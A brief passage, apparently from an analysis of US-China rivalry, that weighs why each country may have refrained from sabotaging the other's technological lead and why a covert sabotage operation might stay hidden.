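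The United States and China may also have held back for different reasons. If American leaders thought their own companies were ahead, they had less to prevent. China would then have had more reason to consider sabotage, but almost nothing is public about whether its leaders did. A successful covert operation might never have become public, because the attacker would want to hide it and the victim might keep quiet to avoid revealing a weakness or facing pressure to retaliate.
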